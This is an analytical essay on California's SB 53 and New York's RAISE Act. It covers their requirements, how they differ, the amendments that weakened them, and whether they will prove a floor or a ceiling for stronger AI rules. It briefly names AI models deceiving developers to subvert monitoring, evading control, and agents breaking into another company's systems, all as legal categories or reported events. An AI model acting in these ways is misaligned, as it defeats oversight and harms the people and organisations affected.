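# Floor or Ceiling: Whether AI Transparency Laws Lead to Stronger Rules or Forestall Them

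## From voluntary safety frameworks to state law

A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build the most capable artificial intelligence models, known as frontier models. Until September 2025, no American statute specifically addressed the most serious risks of building them, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. California enacted the first that month, SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), and New York followed in December with the RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act). Both laws mainly require the largest developers to publish a document on how they manage catastrophic risk, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. They are transparency laws, meaning that they require companies to disclose and follow their own safety practices but do not set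 the level of safety.

People mostly agree on what the two laws contain, but some expect legislators to build stricter rules on top of them, while others expect the laws to take the place of stricter rules. Both groups draw on the laws' origins in company promises and a much stronger bill that failed.

### What the companies had already promised

Both laws centre on safety frameworks, which existed before either law. In a safety framework, which the statutes call a frontier AI framework, a developer describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk from its models. Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds. The developer defines a level of dangerous ability in advance, tests new models against it, and plans extra safeguards for any model that reaches it.

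*SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a July 2025 hearing, gives two examples of developers reporting that their models were approaching risk thresholds the companies had set. Under Google's framework, a model reaches the "critical capability level" for hacking if it significantly assists high-impact cyberattacks and cuts their cost by a factor of ten or more. Google disclosed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had set off an early warning for this level and that a revised version might reach it in the following months. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models were on the cusp of giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, which would cross its "high risk" threshold.

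In July 2023 the White House secured voluntary commitments on safety and evaluation from leading developers, as OpenAI (2024) recalled in a letter to California's legislature. More pledges followed at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. According to Senator Scott Wiener's July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that committed to safety testing and written safety protocols. Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both California bills discussed here.

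A company can weaken or drop a safety pledge without breaking any law. Whistleblower statutes mostly protect people who report a violation of law, so an employee who revealed that her employer had released a model in breach of its own safety policy might have had no protection. The Assembly committee also complained that model cards, the disclosures that developers publish with a new model, varied so widely in detail that some models could look safer than others merely because their developers described them differently.

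In a podcast conversation after SB 53 became law (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener's *Scaling Laws*, 2025), Senator Wiener said that startup founders and people at AI companies had told him at a series of dinners that they worried the public was relying on "non-binding pledges". He first tried to address the problem with SB 1047.

### The stronger bill that failed

SB 1047 passed the California legislature at the end of August 2024. It covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. It differed from a transparency law in consisting largely of substantive mandates, rules that themselves set what a developer must or may not do.

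The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required a developer, before training a model, to have a written safety protocol, protection against theft and tampering, and the capability for a "full shutdown". A full shutdown meant stopping the training run, the model, and every derivative under the developer's control. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. The bill forbade release if the risk of such a harm was unreasonable. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year, and the developer would have had to publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. The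 bill would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee the scheme.

The bill would also have let the attorney general sue a developer whose violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat violation, with damages on top. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could have compared its safety protocol with those of developers of similarly powerful models. A company that wrote a weak protocol and followed it fully could therefore still have lost in court, whereas complying with a transparency law mostly means following the company's own protocol.

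Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) listed Google, the open-source organisation Mozilla, and eight California Democrats in Congress as opponents of the bill. The members of Congress, led by Zoe Lofgren, objected that methods for understanding and reducing AI risk were still at an early stage, and that the bill focused on extreme and hypothetical dangers. In a second letter four days later, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) credited Wiener and the Assembly with late improvements but still found "substantial problems with the underlying construct". NetChoice, a technology trade association, circulated the *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), which complained that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse".

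OpenAI objected to the state writing the rules. Its letter endorsed the aim of safe development but argued that national security questions belong to the federal government, and that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* reported that some former employees pointed out that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had repeatedly called for regulation but now opposed this bill. Anthropic leaned slightly in favor of the bill. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the governor that after amendments the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain of this.

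Wiener has cited polls that put public support near 80 percent. Kevin Frazier, one of the podcast's hosts, doubted that such polls measure much, because respondents know little about the subject and the dangers sound frightening. His caution seems fair, and whatever the polls showed, the decision was up to one man.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024) gave two main reasons in *SB 1047 Veto Message*. First, the bill selected models by their size and cost, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous. Second, it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, even when the model was not used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on an empirical study of where the technology was heading. He agreed with the bill's author that the state should not wait for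 a catastrophe, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that a California-only approach might well be justified while Congress did nothing.

Newsom had complained about selecting models by size, but SB 53, which he signed exactly a year later, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and reserves its heavier duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It omits the earlier bill's audits, shutdown requirement and ban on unreasonably risky releases. This suggests that the governor objected more to the duties than to the choice of models, though his message put the choice of models first.

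### The expert report and "trust but verify"

After the veto, Newsom asked three academics to work out what California should do instead: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Their working group circulated a draft in March 2025 and published the final report on 17 June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sets out eight principles under the motto "trust but verify" and does not endorse any particular bill.

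The "trust" half rests on developers knowing more about their models than anyone else, so policy should get them to publish what they know, including their safety practices and the results of tests before release. The group cited the tobacco industry as a warning, because its companies had concealed what they knew about smoking and cancer. The "verify" half is needed because a company's account of itself is partial, and even an honest developer does not fully understand a technology this new. The group named several checks: independent third-party evaluation, with legal protection for the evaluators; protection for whistleblowers; and a system for reporting harmful events once a model is in use. It warned that transparency on its own "is not sufficient without a broader ecosystem to complement it".

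The group also recommended "evidence-generating" policy, reasoning that rules which produce information now allow better rules later. But it warned, drawing on the history of the internet, that early choices create path dependence, in which a first design tends to shape everything after it. If both points are right, a disclosure law could help legislators learn what to require next, but it could equally get them into the habit of requiring only disclosure.

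Wiener had meanwhile started again with the two least controversial pieces of SB 1047, a plan for a public computing cluster and protection for whistleblowers. In July 2025 he added disclosure and incident-reporting duties from the report. His office said the result put the companies' voluntary commitments into law, so that a developer that kept its promises would not be at a disadvantage to one that did not. The Assembly committee called the approach "light-touch" and noted that the bill prescribed no particular standards for the safety plans. The committee's amendments would have added yearly third-party audits from 2030, but the signed law contains neither an audit mandate nor a kill switch, as Mission Local recounted in 2026. It does include whistleblower protection and incident reporting, so California adopted some of the group's means of verification but not outside audits. In *Governor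 Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025), the three academics praised the law in measured terms, saying it "moves us towards" the principles in their report.

New York went through a similar process a few months later. Its legislature had passed the RAISE Act by mid-July 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the agreement that a second bill, known in New York as a chapter amendment, would change it.

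| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| 17 June 2025 | The working group publishes its final report |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| 19 December 2025 | Hochul signs the RAISE Act |
| January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |
| 27 March 2026 | The chapter amendment to the RAISE Act becomes law |
| January 2027 | The RAISE Act takes effect |

### A floor and two kinds of ceiling

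A floor is a minimum standard that later laws or other jurisdictions may exceed. A legislature can write this into a statute. SB 1047 included a clause making its duties "cumulative with any other duties" that other laws imposed, so complying with it would not excuse anyone from stricter requirements.

"Ceiling" has two meanings, and people arguing about these laws often switch between them. A legal ceiling is a standard that a statute forbids lower levels of government to exceed. It works through preemption, in which the law of a higher level of government displaces state or local law. Congress could create a legal ceiling for AI by passing a national standard and barring the states from going further. It could also bar state rules without setting a national standard. In the summer of 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI.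 Wiener told Frazier and colleagues that he would welcome a good federal law, but that a "watered-down" one combined with preemption would be a problem. A state statute can limit cities and counties but cannot stop the same legislature from passing something stronger the following year, so a legal ceiling on AI safety legislation in California or New York would have to come from the federal government.

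A political ceiling is a standard that governments may lawfully exceed but in practice do not, because its existence weakens the push for stronger rules.

One law can be a legal floor and a political ceiling at the same time. Suppose a state orders every factory to publish a fire-safety plan. The law is a legal floor because the legislature can still require sprinklers a year later. But when a member introduces a sprinkler bill, factory owners argue that the state has already dealt with factory fires and should see how the plans work out, and legislators who spent the last session on the subject let the bill die in committee. If the first law is the reason the bill died, it acted as a political ceiling. The bill might have died anyway, so a political ceiling is much harder to prove than a legal one, which anyone can find by reading the statute.

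A 2026 email from Newsom's office contains both readings. OpenAI's AI agents had broken into another company's systems that summer, and Mission Local asked about Newsom's veto of SB 1047. A spokesperson replied that the question ignored the governor's signing of SB 53, which is the factory owners' argument. The next sentence described SB 53 in terms that fit a floor, as "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

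On the floor view, transparency laws give states the information, legal mechanisms and precedent they need for stricter rules. On the ceiling view, the laws mostly write down what companies were already doing, and they let opponents of stronger rules argue that the issue is settled. A third group favours a single uniform standard, as OpenAI did in its 2024 letter. This group sees each state's freedom to go further as the problem, because every state that does so adds another set of rules for the same few developers.

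## What the California and New York laws require

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act before California's passed SB 53, but the version New York settled on in March 2026 copies most of California's wording. Both laws include the finding that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as a best practice. Both legislatures acted anyway because, they said, some developers were not publishing consistent or sufficient information. The California text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation. New York's is in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the chapter amendment that replaced the original act. Since the leading companies already did much of what the laws require, the effect of each duty depends on what making it legally binding adds.

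### Who is covered, and for which risks

A company becomes a frontier developer once it trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes any further training the developer does on an existing model. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers must have a safety framework and report to the state on their internal use of models.

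Just after Newsom signed SB 53, the San Francisco Public Press reported that the law covered only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. The group may grow. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold today, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

Almost every duty in the two laws concerns catastrophic risk, which both define in the same way. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of the following:

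- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes dangerous information available in much the same form elsewhere, lawful federal government activity, and falls in a company's share price. It also seems to exclude a billion-dollar cyberattack in which a criminal closely directs the model, because a human is overseeing the attack. Neither law covers harms such as discrimination or fraud against individual customers.

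The laws differ mainly in deadlines, penalties and administration.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Territory | No express limit | Models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
| Exemption for academic research | None | Accredited New York colleges and universities |
| Safety framework (large developers) | Must describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics | Must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same ten |
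| Report with each new model | Basic facts from all; risk summaries from large developers | Same |
| Summaries of risk from internal use (large developers) | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the state office agrees to |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining, or having reason to believe, that it occurred |
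| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| False or misleading statements | Unlawful, unless reasonable and in good faith | Same |
| Whistleblower protection | For employees who work on safety risks | No provision |
| Registration (large developers) | None | Disclosure statement every two years, plus a share of the state's costs |
| Agency that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
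| Who can seek penalties for breaches of the main duties | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* points out that SB 53 has no territorial clause, so it may reach developers based outside California. This difference from the RAISE Act has little practical effect on the five companies, because they offer their models in both states.

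### Safety frameworks

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten topics. The framework must describe how the company draws on outside standards, defines and tests for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, and reviews the results before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. It must also describe how the company uses third-party assessors, responds to safety incidents, and protects model weights from theft. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. The remaining topics are the internal governance that puts all this into practice, updates to the framework, and the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

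For each topic, the company has to describe its approach. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the nearly final bill, explained that developers need only state "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a developer that never used outside assessors could comply by saying so. New York's requirement to describe each topic "in detail" gives its attorney general slightly stronger grounds for challenging a vague description. Morrison Foerster nevertheless describes the required frameworks as identical, and for a company writing one document for both states they probably are.

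*Introducing SB53.info*, a 2025 post launching an annotated guide to the bill, gives the most detailed comparison of the bill's requirements with developers' existing policies. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta already had written policies meeting many of the requirements, while xAI had a draft that met only a few. Most developers would therefore not have to do anything "qualitatively new", though they would have to make their existing policies more robust. The post assessed a draft of SB 53 that was stricter than the final law, so the signed version probably required even less of them.

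The laws add a legal duty to follow these policies. A developer that breaks its framework can now face a civil penalty, and one that makes a material change must publish the new version with a justification. The laws also require every large developer to have a framework, so a company without a finished policy, as xAI then was, must write one, and a company that adopted one voluntarily can no longer abandon it.

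### Reports on new models

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer's report need only give the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and any other steps they took to fulfil their framework.

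A model card satisfies the requirement if it contains this information. According to *Introducing SB53.info*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had consistently published model cards with their recent frontier models, and these cards probably already met most of the draft's requirements. The post predicted that the three companies would have to disclose more about outside testing, and that developers such as xAI, which generally did not publish model cards, would have to start publishing them.

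The laws do less to address the uneven quality of model cards, which the Assembly committee had complained about earlier in 2025. Both legislatures called for "standardized" disclosure in their findings, but neither law prescribes a format, a set of tests or a minimum level of detail. SB 53 encourages developers to match or exceed industry best practice in these reports but expressly does not require it. Two companies might both comply even if one summarised its biological weapons testing in a paragraph and the other in thirty pages.

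Developers may also redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. As the San Francisco Public Press noted, SB 53 does not authorize the government to review the redacted text. The attorney general could presumably ask for it in a lawsuit, but would first need grounds to sue.

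### Risks from internal use

A developer can use a powerful model internally, for example to write code or do research, for months before releasing it. A transparency report is due only on release, too late to reveal any danger during those months. Both laws therefore require large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use.

The duty to give the state summaries of internal-use assessments departs more from earlier practice than the publishing duties do. The legislatures' finding about voluntary practice covers only creating, using and publishing frameworks, and SB 53 had to order the Office of Emergency Services to set up a confidential channel for the summaries. The summaries are exempt from public records requests, so the public gains nothing directly. The state also depends on the company's choice of what to assess,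 since neither law specifies what an internal-use assessment must examine.

### Critical safety incidents

Both laws list the same four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or removes them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury;
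- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the last can occur without anyone being harmed. If thieves copy the weights of a leading model but are not known to have used them, neither state requires the developer to report the theft as a critical safety incident. If the thieves later use the model in an attack that injures someone, the duty begins, but by then the stolen copy may have been in circulation for months.

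Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the groups that sponsored SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that theft matters by itself because someone with full control of a stolen model's weights can train away any safeguards it still has. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, which studies threats to humanity's survival, argued that the removal of weights should be a "huge, huge red flag" for the authorities. Their point is hard to answer if reporting is meant to give the state time to respond. A harm requirement is easier to defend as a way to spare a small state office from reports of every failed break-in, though a rule limited to successful thefts would have done that too.

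The deadlines also start at different points. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has, so a company cannot gain time by delaying its formal conclusion. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, both laws require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

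Before SB 53, California had no official channel for such reports. *Introducing SB53.info* gave the example of a developer whose model weights had been stolen, and whose best option was probably to email the attorney general's office. The law created a channel for both companies and the public, but under its final wording the developer in that example would still not have to report the theft.

The agencies must review developers' reports and summarise them each year in anonymised form, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a November report on how to carry out SB 53, concluded that California would still need to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

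### False statements and whistleblowers

A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead anyone about whether it is following its framework. Neither ban applies to a statement made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. The bans give legal weight to the model cards and policies that companies used to publish voluntarily. They also cover statements outside the required documents, so an executive who exaggerates a model's safeguards in an interview could put the company in breach.

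SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not silence or punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Protection for reporting such a danger is new in California law. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. She can bring the case herself and recover her legal fees. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who makes a report through it.

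Other employees are protected less directly. A developer that violates its own framework now also violates a statute, so an engineer outside the safety team who reports the violation is covered by California's general whistleblower law. This protection was missing when safety policies were only promises. SB 53 expressly preserves employees' rights under the general law.

New York's amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, an omission Morrison Foerster lists among the differences between the laws. Mondaq says that California, New York and Illinois all require whistleblower protection, but the statute does not support this for New York.

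### Enforcement and penalties

In both states, only the attorney general can sue for penalties over the main duties. A developer can be penalized for failing to publish or send a required document, making a false statement, failing to report an incident, or violating its own framework. These penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that conceals a critical safety incident breaks the law in either state, but neither law sets a penalty for doing so.

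California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large, and it is negligible for Google or Meta. The San Francisco Public Press divided the maximum by the law's threshold of 50 casualties to get $20,000 per life. That figure is misleading because the penalty is for breaching a duty and isn't directly tied to the number of victims. A developer that published everything required, followed its framework and reported on time would owe nothing under SB 53 even if its model killed thousands, although the victims could still sue under other laws. Tsalidis thought that even a low fine sends a message to companies that treat compliance as a transaction. Publicity and the cost of a lawsuit would probably matter more to them than the fine itself.

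The attorney general has to learn of a violation before bringing a case. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions. The group also quoted Newsom's remark that the bill "does a little, not enough". Singer and colleagues, by contrast, describe SB 53 as empowering government bodies to verify what companies claim. The law's text is closer to the advocacy group's description. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports and receives risk summaries, but the companies write both, and SB 53 does not authorise the office to inspect a developer or test a model.

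New York's law creates somewhat more administrative structure than California's. It sets up an office that can make rules, and large developers pay for the office's work in proportionate shares. Each large developer must file a disclosure statement identifying itself, its major owners and three contacts, and the office publishes a list of those that have filed. After a hearing, the office can itself impose a penalty of $1,000 a day on a developer that fails to file, or that files false information and does not correct it.

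### What neither law requires

Neither law requires an independent audit. Large developers must describe their approach to using third parties and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in testing a model, but they decide how much outside testing to have. Illinois became the first state to require annual third-party audits of large frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026.

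Neither law requires a particular level of safety. Each company sets its own capability thresholds and chooses its own safeguards. Both legislatures wrote in their findings that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but neither made due care a legal duty. A developer could conclude that its model posed a high catastrophic risk, publish a summary of that conclusion and still release the model, if its framework allowed this.

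Neither state can block a release because a model is too dangerous. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred releases that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), but the amended act does not. New York forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This requirement resembles a licence, but the information listed for the statement concerns the company's identity and ownership, and the act does not authorise the office to reject a filing because of what the model can do.

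### What the last amendments removed from SB 53

California's bill was considerably stronger in the summer of 2025. The Assembly Appropriations Committee released it on 29 August with an amendment that weakened it, and by 5 September a further round had made dozens of changes. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill's narrowing was meant to address opponents' concerns. Its list includes these changes:

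| Subject | Earlier version | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Revenue threshold for large developers | $100 million | $500 million |
| Critical safety incidents | Some categories included events that had not caused harm | Those categories require actual harm |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Subject to public disclosure | Confidential summaries to the state |
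| False statements | No exemption for good faith | Exempt if reasonable and in good faith |
| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Employees only |

The audit clause that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added in July would have required the auditor to check whether the company had substantially complied with its own safety protocol and to send the attorney general a high-level summary within 30 days. This would have given the state regular evidence that the company had not written itself, though it would not have set a safety standard either. *Introducing SB53.info* observed that no major AI developer was publicly known to have undergone a safety audit, so this was probably the duty that went furthest beyond existing practice.

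The July draft would have required developers to report the theft or unauthorised modification of model weights where this could lead to safety risks. The amendment of 5 September changed a few words to limit this duty to cases of death or injury. The earlier bill had also required companies to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail". California dropped that phrase, and New York's amended act partly restores it.

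A few amendments strengthened the bill, though not enough to offset the loss of the audits. The drafters lowered the number of casualties that makes a risk catastrophic from 100 to 50, after Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan questioned the higher figure in a hearing. They also extended incident reporting and whistleblower protection to frontier developers below the revenue threshold.

Who asked for which cut remains unclear. Wiener's communications director told the San Francisco Public Press that the changes came from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. When the newspaper asked who had made the individual edits and why, Wiener's staff said they could not answer.

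## The case that the laws are a floor

### Anthropic's endorsement

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it (Anthropic, 2025). It was the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster. The company would have preferred a federal law to "a patchwork of state regulations", but it did not expect AI development to pause until Washington agreed on one.

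Anthropic's main concern was that competition would give developers of increasingly powerful models "growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". Suppose one developer publishes its tests for biological weapons risk, including the worrying results, and a rival publishes nothing. The first developer gets bad headlines and the rival looks safer, so the first has a reason to publish less next time. A legal duty on both companies to publish removes that reason. Amodei told KQED that Anthropic already did what the bill required while staying profitable and growing fast, and that other large companies could do the same.

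Anthropic called the bill "a strong regulatory foundation" and named three gaps to fill later. It said that the threshold of 10^26 operations might miss some powerful models, that developers should have to give more detail about their tests and safeguards, and that regulators should be able to update the rules as the technology changes. New York has since partly filled the last two gaps by requiring frameworks to describe each topic "in detail" and by creating an office that can make rules.

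Anthropic's proposals for building on SB 53 were mostly for better disclosure and more adaptable rules. They did not include audits, although legislators had cut the bill's audit clause that summer. Anthropic also did not ask for a required level of safety or a power to block releases. Amodei said SB 53 could go further, but he thought the "precise tests" in SB 1047 would soon have gone out of date. A regulator with the power to update rules could in principle go well beyond disclosure, but the endorsement did not commit Anthropic to supporting that.

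### The sponsors' claims

New York's sponsors were the first to make the word "floor" prominent. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported that Assembly member Alex Bores said on the day of the signing that the RAISE Act's supporters had "raised the floor for what AI safety legislation can look like". *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), a New York State Senate press release from his co-sponsor, Senator Andrew Gounardes, called the act "a new floor for AI safety". Gounardes's release was describing the least that a large developer must do, while Bores was describing the least that legislatures can offer in the next bill. Someone who thinks the laws are a political ceiling could accept the release's claim and reject Bores's.

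Bores expected more legislation to follow the RAISE Act. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* quotes him as saying the act laid a foundation "for greater disclosure, learning, and legislative action in years to come". Two months later, while running for Congress, he published an eight-point federal plan. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem* reported that the plan would apply the act nationally and restore the independent safety testing that was in his original bill but not in the version Hochul signed.

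Wiener has argued similarly in California. In February 2026 he said that SB 53 would make a good national standard and that third-party audits could return under the state's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). He added that the law, then one month in force, was too new to judge. That November he won a seat in Congress. According to Entrevue's *A New Face in US Congress to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, his priorities there are a federal regulator with real powers, required testing and audits, and an emergency stop mechanism. He also opposes broad preemption because he wants states to remain free to experiment.

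Both men accepted what their governors would sign and kept asking for the rest of what they wanted. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, likewise told Andrews that legislators should treat the two laws as "the starting point, not the finish line".

### Evidence first, stricter rules later

The most developed argument for the floor view comes from the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on carrying out SB 53. Singer and colleagues start from what they call an evidence dilemma, in which AI changes so quickly that legislators risk entrenching rules that do not work if they act early and leaving the public exposed to serious harm if they wait. A transparency law lets them act now without guessing. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, the government checks the claims, and legislators use what they learn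 to write the next set of rules. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes California's approach similarly, as starting with structured transparency and building an evidence base for later regulation.

On this argument, a transparency law that never changed would have failed at its main purpose. Singer and colleagues write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter" in how the United States governs advanced AI. They want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and to prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates the research that produces better AI.

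They also warn that California's first decisions on implementation, such as how much detail to demand in a framework, will shape its management of risk "for years to come". The 2025 working group had made the same point about path dependence. They recommend getting these early choices right, so whether the law serves as a floor depends on officials as well as on the statute.

### What the supporters have at stake

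The level playing field Anthropic asked for was also in its commercial interest, because SB 53 mostly burdened rivals with weaker policies. The company has since become a large political donor. Transformer reported in February 2026 that it had given $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation. The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* put its donations for the year at $40 million.

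Public First Action provided more than $3 million in support for Wiener's campaign, according to Entrevue. Wiener told critics that the group had backed him because he was the first elected official in the country to introduce AI regulation and get it adopted. *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'* (Gioino, 2026) reported that the group also spent on Bores's behalf and that many of his own donors worked in the AI industry. Leading the Future, a political committee funded in part by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent more than $7.6 million against Bores because of the RAISE Act, and he lost. Anthropic's money probably does not explain what either sponsor believes. Wiener was proposing audits and shutdown requirements in 2024, and Bores's 2025 bill was stricter than the law that passed.

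The Carnegie authors have a different kind of stake. Scott Singer was a lead writer of the 2025 California report, in which Bommasani and colleagues set out "trust but verify", and of the 2026 report on carrying it out. Cuéllar, who now works at Anthropic, co-led the first report, praised SB 53 when Newsom signed it, and helped write the second. Dean Ball, a member of the 2026 report's advisory group, has joined OpenAI. Michael Chen, one of its writers, has moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' reports under SB 53. The authors disclose these moves and state that all three finished their work on the report beforehand.

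People who designed an approach have an incentive to judge it a sound first step, so their criticism deserves more weight than their praise. This is especially true of their finding that California must still make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

Supporters make four claims about how a modest law could lead to a stronger one. The law could stop companies from backsliding, produce evidence, train the agencies that would enforce stricter rules, or provide a text that other states can copy and extend. Any of these claims could be true even if the others are not.

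### No backsliding

This claim is true only if companies would have cut their safety practices without the law, and if the law covers the practices they would have cut. The competitive pressure Anthropic described makes the first condition plausible, though nobody can observe what the companies would have done.

The second condition holds only in part. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) points out that a company may change its framework if it publishes its reasons within thirty days. A developer could raise the threshold at which it adds safeguards, or drop a safeguard, and still comply with SB 53.

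Supporters can reply that the company must now do this in public and give a reason. That answers the objection about disclosure, which is what Anthropic claimed when its endorsement promised a playing field "where disclosure is mandatory, not optional". The reply is weaker on the level of safety, because it relies on companies caring about the publicity. But once every large developer has a legal duty to publish, a legislature that wants to limit such changes can amend a document that already exists instead of having to persuade companies to write one.

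### Evidence

The evidence claim holds only if companies report the events that matter, in enough detail to learn from, and someone in government understands the reports. The lessons must then reach legislators before becoming outdated, and legislators must be willing to act on them.

The first link is probably the weakest, because SB 53 mostly exempts incidents that have not yet caused harm. Singer and Phillips-Robins warn that losing this information could make it harder for governments to deal with future harms. Near misses are often the most useful events to study, because they show how a failure begins while there is still time to prevent one. Aviation regulators, for example, would learn far less if airlines reported only crashes.

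But incident reports are only one source of evidence. Companies send California their summaries of risk from internal use whether or not anyone has been hurt, and researchers can compare companies' published frameworks and risk assessments. According to *What They Are Saying*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, the European Union's AI Act requires more detailed disclosures, but companies make them privately to a government agency. The press release also describes the duty to report deception by a model as the first of its kind in the world.

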